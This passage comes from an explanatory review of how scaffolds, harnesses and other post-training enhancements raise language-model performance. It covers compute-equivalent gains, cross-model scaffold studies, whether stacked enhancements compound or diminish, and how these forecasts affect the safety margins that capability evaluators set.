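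Researchers can also measure the CEG on loss, which removes the benchmark's ceiling. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI, describes experiments by Josephson's team at the University of Chicago. The team trained a small language model of 165 million parameters with and without known design improvements, and measured how much compute each one saved in reaching the same loss. Three improvements together gave a CEG of about 3.5.

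Josephson's review of earlier work suggests that the biggest advances, those equivalent to a 10- to 50-fold or larger increase in training compute, do little for small models or even hurt them, and help only at large scale. One of the improvements his team tested, a way of saving memory, gave no gain in training their small model. If he is right, some gains grow with model size even on a scale without a test ceiling. But the team ran its experiments at a single size and relied on the literature for the pattern across sizes. The improvements also change how a developer trains the model, so they aren't enhancements in the sense used here. A scaffold or a majority vote doesn't change a model's predictions on a fixed text, so its gain in loss is zero however much it helps, and for most enhancements benchmarks are the only way to measure the gain.

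A practical check is to repeat the measurement on a harder test of the same skill. If plain models of different sizes separate again there, scores on the first test had flattened and its CEG should be discarded. If they still score alike, well above the floor, the evidence for diminishing returns is much stronger.

### Whether to keep the measure

Lifland and colleagues initially used the CEG but came to doubt it. They tentatively advise researchers to work mostly with trends in raw performance, especially for claims about long periods. One reason is that the curve flattens, so a very high CEG is some evidence that an enhanced model performs well but also substantial evidence that scaling has slowed on that task.

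Their other main objection is that the measure becomes undefined over large factors. A developer can double a model's training compute and leave nearly everything else unchanged, but using 10,000 times the compute would require different data and training methods. It is unclear which of these changes count as "more compute" and which as new algorithms. If none are allowed, the enhancement will look enormously valuable because simply scaling up the compute works so badly. They also doubt that enhancements can replace compute without limit. They suggest it would be practically impossible to enhance GPT-2 until it matched GPT-4 at competitive programming, so the CEG for GPT-2 on that task must have a limit below 10,000.

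Davidson and colleagues already acknowledge many of these problems and defend the measure as a rough one. Experiments can identify the cases where more compute barely improves scores, and analysts can then correct or drop them. Many uncertain estimates can still be informative together, and theirs suggest that cheap enhancements often improve performance as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in pre-training compute would. Raw performance trends don't provide the multiplier that forecasts of effective compute need, and they can't be used to combine results from a programming benchmark and a science quiz.

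The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Lifland and colleagues also see value in the CEG for small changes. In most of those cases, there are plain models that score above and below the enhanced model. Those two models bound the CEG, as in "between 1 and 10" for GPT-3.5 with Reflexion, without the use of a score scale or a curve. Outside that range, reports should give the slope alongside the CEG, so that readers can see whether a CEG of 1,000 comes from a large gain in score or a flat curve.

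Researchers can't directly measure how much extra compute an enhancement is worth for the strongest models, because no larger plain model exists to compare them with. For those models, it is better to report the compute saved, which depends on how small an enhanced model can be and still match the best plain one. Researchers can measure this by running the enhancement on smaller models that already exist.

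## Studies that vary the model and the scaffold together

Testing whether a scaffold helps stronger models less requires running several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks. Lifland and colleagues had found too few results of this kind to fill in their grid of models and enhancements. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026 but disagree about the direction of the trend. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline and how each group turned a table of scores into one number per model.

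### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace tested five models on the two easier levels of GAIA, with three attempts at each of the 53 Level 1 and 86 Level 2 questions. The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, all with extended reasoning switched off. The scaffolds included the ReAct loop, Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model writes a plan, carries it out with tools and checks the answer, starting again if the answer is wrong. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a full plan without tools and then follows it.

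He measured the scaffold's effect on each model as the model's best score minus its worst across the three scaffolds. He had expected the flagship models to show the smallest gaps.

A software fault complicates the result. During the experiment, Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that the company's own software library could not read, and 314 Claude runs ended early, all in the two planning scaffolds. The ReAct runs, which used a different web tool, were not affected. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, both with the faulty runs counted as failures and with them left out.

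| | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus | Gemini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, faulty runs count as failures | 23.3 | 6.9 | 12.6 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Level 1, faulty runs excluded | 25.0 | 13.4 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Level 2, faulty runs count as failures | 20.2 | 9.7 | 14.0 | 16.7 | 5.8 |
| Level 2, faulty runs excluded | 26.2 | 22.1 | 27.9 | 16.7 | 5.8 |

With the faulty runs excluded, the Claude gaps at Level 1 shrink from the cheapest model to the most expensive, as Starace predicted. At Level 2 they are large for all three models, and largest for Opus.

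Excluding the faulty runs changes the results this much because the fault affected only some scaffolds. At Level 2, it ended 43 of Opus's 258 runs with Planner-Actor-Rater. Opus answered correctly in 180 runs, which is 69.8% of all runs and 83.7% of the unaffected ones, while its ReAct score stayed at 55.8%. At Level 1, ReAct was Opus's best scaffold when the faulty runs counted as failures. Leaving them out raised the scores of the other two scaffolds and closed the gap.

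Leaving the runs out assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. But the fault occurred where the evaluation software had deleted earlier web addresses from the model's context to save space. This happens in long runs, which are probably more common on hard questions, so the true score probably lies between the two figures. That puts the gain from ReAct to Planner-Actor-Rater between 14.0 and 27.9 points for Opus, 9.7 and 22.1 for Sonnet, and 11.2 and 19.3 for Haiku. These ranges overlap too much to rank the three models. Even with the faulty runs excluded, the 95% intervals for the Level 2 gaps run from 21 to 36 points for Opus, 13 to 33 for Sonnet, and 17 to 36 for Haiku. The Level 2 results are evidence against the gap shrinking with model size, but they are no real evidence that it grows.

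The gap between the best and worst scaffolds is also a biased measure, because it can't be negative. Judging from the sampling error of the pairwise differences, three equally good scaffolds would show a gap of about 4 points at Level 1 by chance, which is more than the gap for Opus (2.9) or GPT-5.5 (3.8). For the same reason, an interval that excludes zero is little evidence that the scaffolds differ. GPT-5.5's Level 2 gap has an interval of 1.9 to 13.2 points, yet none of the three pairwise differences is distinguishable from zero.

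Starace offers two explanations for the contrast between the levels and says he can't tell from his data which is right. Scaffolds may matter more to strong models on hard tasks, or strong models may have less room to differ on easy ones. The 100% limit doesn't fully explain the Level 1 pattern, because the Claude gaps still shrink in log-odds, from 1.12 for Haiku to 0.69 for Sonnet and 0.20 for Opus. But the best Level 1 scores of the three flagship models all fall between 83.6% and 84.9%. If 15% of the questions were unsolvable in this set-up, the corrected gaps would be 1.24, 1.43 and 1.16, with no trend. The 15% figure is only a guess based on how the scores cluster.

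### Which model counts as the stronger one

At Level 2, with the faulty runs excluded, Planner-Actor-Rater raised Opus from 55.8% to 83.7% and Gemini from 69.4% to 75.2%. Opus started behind and finished ahead, so it gained more on every scale. Whether the stronger model gained more depends on how the two are ranked, since Gemini is stronger by ReAct score and Opus is stronger by Planner-Actor-Rater score.

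The same thing happens with any two models whose order changes between scaffolds, so neither score is a fair way to rank them. Starace avoids the problem for the Claude models by using Anthropic's product tiers. If we instead rank all five models by their ReAct scores at Level 2, the gaps are 26.2, 22.1, 27.9, 16.7 and 5.8 points, which is much closer to his original prediction. Part of that decline comes from the ranking method, because a low ReAct score lowers a model's rank and, for four of the five models, also widens its gap.

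Starace also fitted a regression to the log-odds of success on each question, with both levels pooled. Its estimates of the gain over ReAct are:

| Gain over ReAct in log-odds | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus | Gemini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner-Actor-Rater, faulty runs count as failures | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Planner-Actor-Rater, faulty runs excluded | 0.67 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
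| Planner-then-executor, faulty runs count as failures | −0.90 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 1.10 | 0.46 |
| Planner-then-executor, faulty runs excluded | −0.84 | 1.06 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.48 |

Planner-Actor-Rater helps four of the five models about equally when the faulty runs are counted as failures. Opus shows a large benefit only when those runs are excluded, and so does Sonnet.

The comparison with ReAct also changes the tools along with the scaffold. ReAct came with a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so some of the gain may come from the tools. Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had identical tools. At Level 2, Haiku scored 26.2 points lower with planner-then-executor than with Planner-Actor-Rater, while Gemini scored 10.9 points higher. The intervals for both differences exclude zero, and Haiku's difference is still 20.2 points if the faulty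 runs count as failures. Since the two effects have opposite signs, no change of scale can make them equal. The scaffold's effect therefore depends on the model, but two models from different companies aren't enough to show that it depends on size.

### Four measures of one harness's lead

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested four models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card: three Qwen3.5 models, with 0.75, 1.9 and 4.7 billion parameters, and IBM's Granite 4.2, with 3.7 billion. Each model ran in five harnesses on 18 tasks that require it to produce specified files, such as a cleaned data set or a report. A program scores the files from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Wang and Huang wrote the tasks, the scoring program and one of the harnesses, Mingbird. The other harnesses were pi, OpenCode, goose and mini-SWE-agent.

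Mingbird had the highest average score at every model size, and its score rose from 0.664 on the smallest model to 0.968 on the largest. Wang and Huang calculated four measures on a common set of 15 tasks to see whether the choice of harness matters less as models grow. The slopes are the change per tenfold increase in parameters, with 95% intervals.

| Parameters | Best minus worst harness | The same without mini-SWE-agent | Mingbird's lead over goose | Mingbird's lead over its best rival |
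|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 0.653 | 0.533 | 0.523 | 0.461 |
| 1.9 billion | 0.601 | 0.286 | 0.246 | 0.246 |
| 3.7 billion | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.482 | −0.061 |
| 4.7 billion | 0.782 | 0.318 | 0.262 | 0.071 |
| Slope | +0.20 (−0.08 to 0.48) | +0.01 (−0.30 to 0.26) | −0.20 (−0.49 to 0.10) | −0.59 (−0.84 to −0.25) |

The harness's effect seems to grow with model size in the first column, stay the same in the second, and shrink in the last two. Only the slope in the last column is distinguishable from zero.

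The first column rises because of mini-SWE-agent, which requires every reply to contain a shell command in a fixed format. At each of the two smallest sizes, it ended 15 of 18 runs because the model kept getting the format wrong. Its score was 0.01 on the smallest model and only 0.15 on the largest. Because the worst harness scores near the floor, the span mostly depends on how much the best one improves.

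The last column falls because pi's score rose from 0.172 to 0.893. On these 15 tasks, goose is the best rival only at 1.9 billion parameters, so the column doesn't measure the lead over the same rival at every size. Picking the best of four noisy rival scores at each size also makes the lead look smaller than it is, especially where those scores are close together.

Two other features of the design distort the trend. At the largest size, Mingbird and goose both got full marks on 6 of the 15 tasks. Mingbird's lead over goose was 0.436 on the other nine tasks, compared with 0.262 on all 15, so a ceiling effect accounts for much of the apparent decline. The 3.7-billion-parameter model also comes from a different company than the others. On that model, Pi matched Mingbird and OpenCode scored zero, which produces a peak in two columns and a dip in another.

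Wang and Huang conclude that their four model sizes can't show whether the effect of the harness grows or shrinks. They say a valid claim needs baselines that aren't close to failing at every size, tasks that the largest model hasn't saturated, and at least two model families at every size (or a trend within a single family). In their own within-family data, the decline in the lead over goose is just distinguishable from zero, but all of it happens between the first two sizes.

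The choice of baseline alone can change whether a scaffold's lead grows or shrinks with model size. Between the smallest model and the largest, Mingbird's lead over mini-SWE-agent rose from 0.65 to 0.82, its lead over goose fell from 0.51 to 0.25, and its lead over pi fell from 0.48 to 0.08. Mingbird improved by 0.30 in each comparison, while the baselines improved by 0.14, 0.53 and 0.72 respectively. A study with only one plain harness could have attributed any of these trends to Mingbird.

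Meeting the three conditions would not be enough, because the scale matters too. This table compares goose and Mingbird on the smallest and largest models by their average scores on all usable tasks.

| From goose to Mingbird | 0.75 billion | 4.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.186 → 0.664 | 0.718 → 0.968 |
| Gain in score | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the missing credit recovered | 59% | 89% |
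| Gain in log-odds | 2.16 | 2.47 |

Mingbird's advantage over goose halves in score but grows in log-odds and in the share of missing credit recovered. Log-odds are harder to interpret here because the scores include partial credit, but the share recovered has a plain meaning. The interval between the two scaffolds' scores on one model doesn't overlap the interval on the other, so the four scores alone don't settle whether the advantage shrinks or grows. A valid claim either way would also need a scale chosen in advance.

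Scores on the smallest model were unstable. Mingbird averaged 0.664, 0.503 and 0.431 in three rounds with the same settings. Its lead over goose was similar, though, in the two rounds that included goose (0.51 and 0.48). When Wang and Huang repeated 67 comparable runs, 29 gave a different score.

Their experiments on single components suggest why a harness might help weak models more. On the smallest model, pi's runs often got stuck. In one, the model issued a directory-listing command 274 times, 273 of them identical, until its context was full. Mingbird has a rule that blocks such repeated calls. Switching off that rule alone lowered Mingbird's average score by 0.41 and left 8 of 18 tasks without any of the required files. Larger models probably get stuck less often, so they should gain less from such a rule, but Wang and Huang tested it only on the smallest model.

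Mingbird's completion checks prevent the model from finishing until the required files exist and pass some basic tests. They added 0.080, 0.117, 0.003 and −0.004 at the four model sizes, from smallest to largest. The largest model already scored 0.984 without the checks, so they could have added at most 0.016 to its score, which may explain part of the apparent decline in the gain with size.

### Scaffolds that help one model and harm another

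The Holistic Agent Leaderboard publishes results for AI agents on several benchmarks, typically running each model in both a general-purpose scaffold and one built for the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues analysed its results for 18 models. They plotted accuracy in log-odds against the cost of running the model, with an arrow for each change of scaffold showing its effect on both. Cost matters here because a scaffold can raise accuracy just by letting the model use more tokens. Most of the specialised scaffolds improved accuracy, but some did so only with significantly more tokens. In the best cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost.

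On ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific programming tasks, the specialised scaffold made every model more accurate and cheaper. On GAIA, switching to a scaffold called Open Deep Research improved some models and harmed others, which changed their ranking. Gundlach and colleagues measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if they agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. The share of model pairs that keep their order is (1 + τ)/2. On GAIA τ was 0.17, so only about 58% of pairs kept their order, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

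Real changes of order survive any rescaling, but noise can also change the order. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this noise by rerunning the same combinations unchanged. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks. Changing the harness altered about as many task outcomes as a rerun did. Where they could bound the difference between two harnesses, the bound was 2 to 5 points. OpenCode was an exception, trailing by 8 to 9 points on one model and leading by 14 on another.

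If most harness differences in a study are below 5 points, a trend with model strength will be hard to detect for most harness pairs. Comparing two gains involves four scores, and if these are independent and near 75% on 500 tasks, the margin of error for the difference between the gains is about 8 points.

Gundlach and colleagues make no claim about such a trend. They suspect that scaffolds help expensive models more than cheap ones, which would favour the largest AI companies, but say their data are not sufficient to show it. They measure all gains against the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. They note that many of the other scaffolds would look far better against a baseline that allowed no tools. Similarly, a baseline that requires good Python would exaggerate the gains of models that write it badly.

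### How much of the variation belongs to the scaffold

Another way to summarise a table of models and scaffolds is to ask how much of the variation in scores each explains. Gundlach and colleagues found that, once they accounted for cost and benchmark, scaffolds explained more of the variation than models did. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, found almost the opposite. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two scaffolds on tasks from eight scientific fields, in more than 25,000 runs. The models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%.

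These findings are compatible, because a factor's share of the variance depends on how much the tested versions differ. Suppose one model is 1 log-odds unit above average and another is 1 below, while one scaffold is 0.2 above and another is 0.2 below. The scaffold then accounts for about 4% of the variance. If the models are only 0.2 above and below average, the scaffold's share rises to 50%, although its effect has not changed.

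Ríos-García and colleagues compared ReAct with a standard tool-calling loop, which works in much the same way, and chose models of very different ability. *Pairing Matters* (2026) uses a wider range of harnesses, including Agentless, which runs a fixed sequence of steps in which the model never chooses a command. Wang and Huang cite a comparison of six open-source harnesses in which one model's success rate differed by up to 44 points. Gundlach and colleagues also remove variation that cost can explain. More capable models usually cost more, so this attributes some of the models' contribution to cost.

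We also can't tell from a variance share whether gains shrink, because a scaffold could add exactly the same amount to every model and still explain 1% or 50% of the variation. Ríos-García and colleagues' estimates of each model's ability are useful here because they come from item response theory applied to a separate set of questions, so the ranking doesn't depend on the scores used to calculate the gains. However, three models are too few to fit a trend, and the leading combinations were already near the ceiling on the easiest tasks.

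### Whether better models need less scaffolding

The most direct evidence for this hypothesis comes from *Beyond the Model* (2026), which compares harnesses on the same models. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, more complex harnesses beat mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line, by 9.6 and 13.6 points with weaker models and by less with stronger ones. Mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode both scored higher with Qwen3.7-Max than with Qwen3-Max, and the gap between them narrowed.

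The SWE-bench gains are in percentage points. If the benchmark's fair ceiling is near 83.6%, a model that scores 75% in mini-SWE-agent can gain at most 8.6 points, so it could not match even the smaller of the two gains. Harnesses that removed a constant share of the avoidable errors would produce this pattern.

The DeepSeek results in the same paper are harder to attribute to a ceiling. OpenCode brought little improvement over mini-SWE-agent for DeepSeek-R1, more for V3 and V3.1, and almost none for V4-Pro, which scored 34.3 in OpenCode and 33.7 in mini-SWE-agent, both far below 100. But the gain rises before it falls, so the trend depends on which models one includes. R1 is the reasoning version of V3 and has the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the difference in gain between them.

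The kind of task may matter as well. Wang and Huang describe a ten-model comparison of mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode in which the gains shrank with capability on bug-fixing benchmarks but grew on open-ended work in software projects. Like Starace's two levels, this fits the idea that gains shrink where strong models already score near the top, but it could also mean that complex harnesses are only useful to strong models on complex work.

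*Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) tests agents on research tasks and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 added 11.5 points in mini-SWE-agent but only 6.1 in Claude Code. It attributes the difference to a rigid harness holding back a strong model. If both gains are measured from the same weaker model, Claude Code's score fell by 5.4 points relative to mini-SWE-agent's when Opus replaced that model. The best combination, Opus in mini-SWE-agent, reached 68.3%, so there was still room for improvement. But there are no repeated runs to compare against, and 5.4 points is close to the size of difference that Liu and Han found hard to separate from noise.

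People also point to the success of very small harnesses. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, examined the source code of eleven coding harnesses and noted that mini-SWE-agent, at about 100 lines, has reported SWE-bench Verified scores in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. They caution that the scores are self-reported and come from different models and dates. A simple harness with a newer model can match a complex one with an older model even if the complex harness would help both models equally.

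Gundlach and colleagues doubt that future models will need less scaffolding, and expect companies to develop models and scaffolds together. Anthropic, for example, can train Claude inside its own harness, Claude Code, and adapt the harness to Claude. The benefit of a harness would then depend on who made the model, and the model's size would matter less. Starace's Level 2 results partly fit this. Once he excluded the faulty runs, Planner-Actor-Rater clearly helped all three Claude models and had no clear effect on Gemini or GPT-5.5. But Starace wrote that scaffold himself, so training inside Anthropic's own harness can't be the whole explanation.

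## Whether gains compound or diminish when enhancements are added up

Developers usually combine several enhancements, such as a long prompt, tools, a harness and some fine-tuning in a coding agent, so forecasters want to know whether the combined gain is larger or smaller than the separate gains suggest. This question has the same form as the one about model size, except that it compares models with and without enhancement A instead of larger and smaller models.

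### Three definitions

Testing whether gains compound or diminish requires scores for the model alone (p₀), with enhancement A, with enhancement B, and with both. Two enhancements compound if their joint gain is larger than their separate gains combined, and they have diminishing returns if it is smaller. The rule for combining the separate gains depends on the scale.

| Scale | The enhancements compound if |
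|---|---|
| Points | joint gain > gain from A + gain from B |
| Odds | joint odds ratio > odds ratio of A × odds ratio of B |
| Compute | joint CEG > CEG of A × CEG of B |

Multiplying odds ratios is the same as adding gains in log-odds, so the second row is also the definition for log-odds.

The interval test applies here too. If both enhancements work alone and each still adds something on top of the other, they compound on some scales and have diminishing returns on others. If one works alone but adds nothing once the other is in place, returns diminish on every scale. If one does nothing alone but helps when combined with the other, they compound on every scale.

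People often use "diminishing" more loosely, to mean that the latest enhancement added fewer points than the one before. Davidson and colleagues reproduce such a sequence for a version of AlphaCode with about a billion parameters. DeepMind added six techniques one after another, and the share of problems solved went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and 12.2%. Each technique's gain depends on the order in which they were added. The fourth added 3.8 points, or 0.49 in log-odds. For a model that already solves 12.2%, the same 0.49 would add 6.2 points. The sequence also doesn't include the later techniques' scores on their own, so it can't show whether any two of them compound.

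### One pair of enhancements, three starting points

Suppose two enhancements each add 1 to a model's log-odds, whether or not the other is present. The table shows the results for models that start at 5%, 50% and 90%.

| Score alone | 5% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| With one enhancement | 12.5% | 73.1% | 96.1% |
| With both | 28.0% | 88.1% | 98.5% |
| Points from the first | 7.5 | 23.1 | 6.1 |
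| Points from the second | 15.5 | 15.0 | 2.4 |
| Score with both if points added up | 20.0% | 96.2% | 102.1% |

The weakest model gains twice as many points from the second enhancement as from the first, which looks like compounding. For the middle model, the second enhancement adds about a third less than the first, and the strongest model seems to have little left to gain from the technique. The columns differ only in starting score. In the last column, adding up the points gives a score above the maximum, so the returns in points had to diminish regardless of what the enhancements did.

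If two enhancements each raise a model's log-odds by the same amount, the second adds more percentage points than the first whenever the score with one enhancement is below 50%. If each raises the log-odds by 1, gains seem to compound for models that start below 26.9% and to diminish for models that start above it.

A constant gain in log-odds removes a larger share of errors as the starting score rises, but multiplies the score by less. Two enhancements that each give such a gain therefore compound when measured by the share of errors removed and show diminishing returns when measured by the ratio of scores, whatever the starting score.

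### How conversion to compute can produce compounding

Compute-equivalent gains look like a way out, since compute has no maximum. But on a straight line of s points per tenfold increase in compute, a gain of d points is worth a factor of 10^(d/s), and multiplying two such factors adds the points in the exponent:

10^(d_A/s) × 10^(d_B/s) = 10^((d_A + d_B)/s)

"The CEGs multiply" and "the points add up" are therefore the same claim. Any departure from additive points reappears in the compute figures, enlarged by the exponent:

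joint CEG / (CEG of A × CEG of B) = 10^((joint gain − d_A − d_B)/s)

The next table converts the invented scores with s = 15, and then with the logistic curve that Lifland and colleagues fitted to HumanEval.

| Score alone | 5% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One enhancement, straight line | 3.17 | 34.7 | 2.54 |
| Both, if the CEGs multiplied | 10 | 1,200 | 6.5 |
| Both, straight line | 34 | 350 | 3.7 |
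| One enhancement, logistic curve | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Both, logistic curve | 52 | 52 | 52 |

On the straight line, the two enhancements together are worth 3.4 times the product of their separate values for the weakest model, and less than a third of the product for the middle one. On the logistic curve, they are worth exactly the product at every starting point. A flatter line makes the apparent compounding larger for the weakest model, so with 5 points per tenfold increase instead of 15, the pair would be worth 39 times the product.

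### LATS and ReAct on HotPotQA

Lifland and colleagues thought they had found two scaffolds that combined well. On HotPotQA, they estimated that ReAct alone was worth a 4-fold increase in compute for GPT-3.5 and LATS alone about 400-fold, so they expected about 1,600-fold if the gains multiplied fully. The row they read as LATS with ReAct gave about 1,848-fold, so ReAct seemed to add slightly more on top of LATS than it did by itself.

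These figures use a slope of 15 points per tenfold increase, taken from *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023), which measured 22.4% for plain GPT-3.5 and 37.2% for plain GPT-4. With that slope, gains of 9 points for ReAct, 39 for LATS and 49 for the combination give the three factors. The separate gains add up to 48 points, so the combination exceeds their sum by one point, or one question out of the 100 that Zhou and colleagues used to test LATS.

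Fitting a logistic curve through the same two plain scores reverses the conclusion. If we take the scores as 22% plain, 31% with ReAct, 61% with LATS and 71% with both, ReAct is worth a factor of 4.4 and LATS a factor of 241, which multiply to about 1,070. The combination is worth about 1,010, slightly less than the product.

The comparison of 1,848 with 1,600 also counts ReAct twice, so it doesn't test LATS with ReAct. Zhou and colleagues built LATS on ReAct, so the row they label plain LATS, at 61%, already includes it. The 71% row adds chain-of-thought prompting, so the model first reasons from its own knowledge and switches to ReAct's searches if that fails.

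The baseline comes from a different experiment as well. Chen and colleagues used 500 questions and a Google search tool, while Zhou and colleagues used their own 100 questions and measured 32% for GPT-3.5 both on its own and with ReAct, so ReAct alone adds nothing to that baseline. Two groups also calculated the figure of 400 differently. Davidson and colleagues subtracted ReAct's 32% from the combination's 71%, and Lifland and colleagues subtracted 22% from 61%. Both differences happen to be 39 points.

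The final version of the LATS paper reports the scores needed to test whether the gains from chain-of-thought prompting and LATS compound. GPT-3.5 scored 32% alone, 34% with chain-of-thought prompting, 63% with LATS and 71% with both. The joint gain of 39 points exceeds the sum of the separate gains by 6 points, which on the straight line makes the pair worth 2.5 times the product of its parts. In log-odds, the surplus is 0.27. But if the four scores are independent, the standard error of the surplus is about 9 points, or 0.43 in log-odds, so the test can't distinguish compounding from diminishing returns.

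The way the combination works suggests using the error-cut scale instead. In this experiment the test environment told the model whether its answer was right, so the second method was tried on exactly the questions the first had failed. If two methods fail independently, their failure rates multiply. LATS failed on 38% of the questions with chain-of-thought prompting alone and on 37% with ReAct, so a fallback from one to the other should fail on 14%, assuming independent failures and the full number of attempts for each. The combination failed on 29%. The two methods seem to fail on many of the same questions, and on this scale their returns diminish considerably.

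Combining self-reflection with search is a better candidate for diminishing returns, because the same paper reports all four scores. The baseline is ReAct's best result from many attempts, since Reflexion and LATS also get many attempts.

| | Without reflection | With reflection | Points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, many attempts | 38% | 51% | 13 | 0.53 |
| LATS search | 58% | 63% | 5 | 0.21 |

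Reflection adds less to search than to plain ReAct on both scales and as a ratio of scores. It also cuts errors by less, 12% with search against 21% with plain ReAct. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reflection and search correct the answers to many of the same questions. A ceiling can't easily explain the pattern, because the two gains would be equal in corrected log-odds only if the highest possible score were about 67%, and the version with chain-of-thought prompting reached 71%. The sample is still too small to be sure that the gains differ, because the 8-point difference between them has a standard error of nearly 10 points.

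### The SaferAI forecast

Lifland and colleagues needed a rule for stacking to forecast the total gain of a released model for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI models. They first estimated a running total for each of the five kinds of enhancement, discounting each new technique for its overlap with earlier ones. They then sorted the five totals from largest (C₀) to smallest (C₄) and combined them with an overlap constant M:

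total CEG = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

The five totals multiply in full if M is 1, and only the largest counts if M is 0. They set M to 0.6, partly by judgement and partly by checking which values gave plausible combinations, and fitted a trend to the result. Total CEG grew by about a factor of ten in training compute per year, but this trend depends heavily on the value chosen for M.

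| Overlap constant M | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold steps per year | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Growth factor per year | 4 | 6 | 10 | 40 |

Lifland and colleagues regard all four values as defensible and ask readers not to take the trend too seriously. Their last totals for the five kinds of enhancement are 169 for data, 161 for choosing among answers, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools. Combined, these give a total CEG of about 1,200 with M = 0.3, 45,000 with M = 0.6 and 2.4 million with M = 0.8.

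M also depends on the scale. When two enhancements have equal CEGs on a straight line, M is the second one's gain in points divided by the first one's. For the invented pair above, M would be 2.06 for the model that starts at 5%, 0.65 for the one at 50% and 0.40 for the one at 90%. On the logistic curve, M is 1 for all three. An analyst who measured M = 0.6 on a benchmark with mid-range scores might therefore have measured only the flattening of percentages near the top.

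Lifland and colleagues cite only one measurement for a higher constant, the HotPotQA result, which they took to imply a value close to 1. Read correctly, the rows do not support a higher constant. Their arguments for a lower constant are stronger. Running many enhancements at once may cost too much, and researchers tend to publish results for each technique on the tasks where it works best, so the techniques may not all help on the same task.

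Davidson and colleagues also expect diminishing returns. They suspect that the joint CEG falls far below the product when several enhancements target the same task, because full multiplication quickly gives absurd numbers. They had too few studies with both separate and joint results to check. The five SaferAI totals multiply to about 860 million, which for GPT-3 would be equivalent to some 13 million times the training compute usually estimated for GPT-4. The result is also implausible on the logistic HumanEval curve, where a factor of 860 million would take a model from 5% to 99.9%, so the straight line isn't the cause. Enhancements must therefore overlap to some extent, although nobody has measured how much.

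The SaferAI write-up argues that a released model's total gain should eventually level off, because the model stays the same while people invent enhancements for it. If GPT-2's total gain grew tenfold each year, it would reach the write-up's limit of 10,000 for competitive programming in four years. At 1.6 tenfold steps per year, it would take two and a half. The combining formula contains no such limit, because the total for each kind of enhancement can keep growing. Near the limit, enhancements that work well alone would add almost nothing to a model that already has the others, and if the added gain reaches zero, returns have diminished whichever scale is used.

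Lifland and colleagues say that this levelling off is still hard to observe. Researchers increasingly design enhancements for the newest and largest models, so there is little data on how a long series of enhancements affects one old model. Newer scaffolds also use more computation per answer, which inflates the trend. But the estimate leaves out enhancements whose CEG nobody could calculate, which lowers it. The write-up assumes that these errors roughly cancel.

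### What stacking does to a safety margin

Safety evaluators need these forecasts to decide how far below the dangerous level to set an alarm. METR's example protocol calls for a margin that covers enhancements made by the developer before the next round of tests and by malicious or reckless outsiders, especially if someone steals the weights. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the European code of practice requires companies to quantify their safety margin. They could state it in points or in log-odds, but the two give different protection.

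Suppose a model is dangerous once it succeeds on 20% of the tasks in one test, or 90% of the tasks in an easier one, and each later enhancement adds 1 to its log-odds of success.

| Dangerous score | 20% | 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm that covers one enhancement | 8.4% | 76.8% |
| Margin in points | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Alarm that covers two enhancements | 3.3% | 54.9% |
| Margin in points | 16.7 | 35.1 |

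For one enhancement the two margins are similar, so an evaluator might adopt a general rule of about 13 points per enhancement. For two enhancements, that rule makes the margin 26 points. On the first test, the alarm would then be below zero, so every model would set it off. On the second, the alarm would be at 64%, and a model scoring just under that would reach about 93% with both enhancements, past the dangerous level. A margin of 2 in log-odds works for both tests, but only if the enhancements add a constant amount in log-odds.

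Low alarm thresholds are also hard to test. With the threshold at 3.3%, a model that truly succeeds 6% of the time would still score below the threshold on a 100-task test about one time in seven.

The choice of overlap constant, M, affects the margin as much as the number of enhancements does. If the HumanEval curve applied, a year's growth in total CEG would raise the log-odds by 0.70 with M = 0.3 and by 1.86 with M = 0.8. For a dangerous level of 20%, the alarm should therefore be set at 11.1% with M = 0.3 and at 3.7% with M = 0.8. For a dangerous level of 90%, it should be set at 82% and 58% respectively.

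Davidson and colleagues note that a developer who keeps the weights private can use a smaller margin by monitoring how customers use the model and blocking risky enhancements. Nobody can do this once the weights are stolen or published, so the margin then has to cover every enhancement people will ever add.
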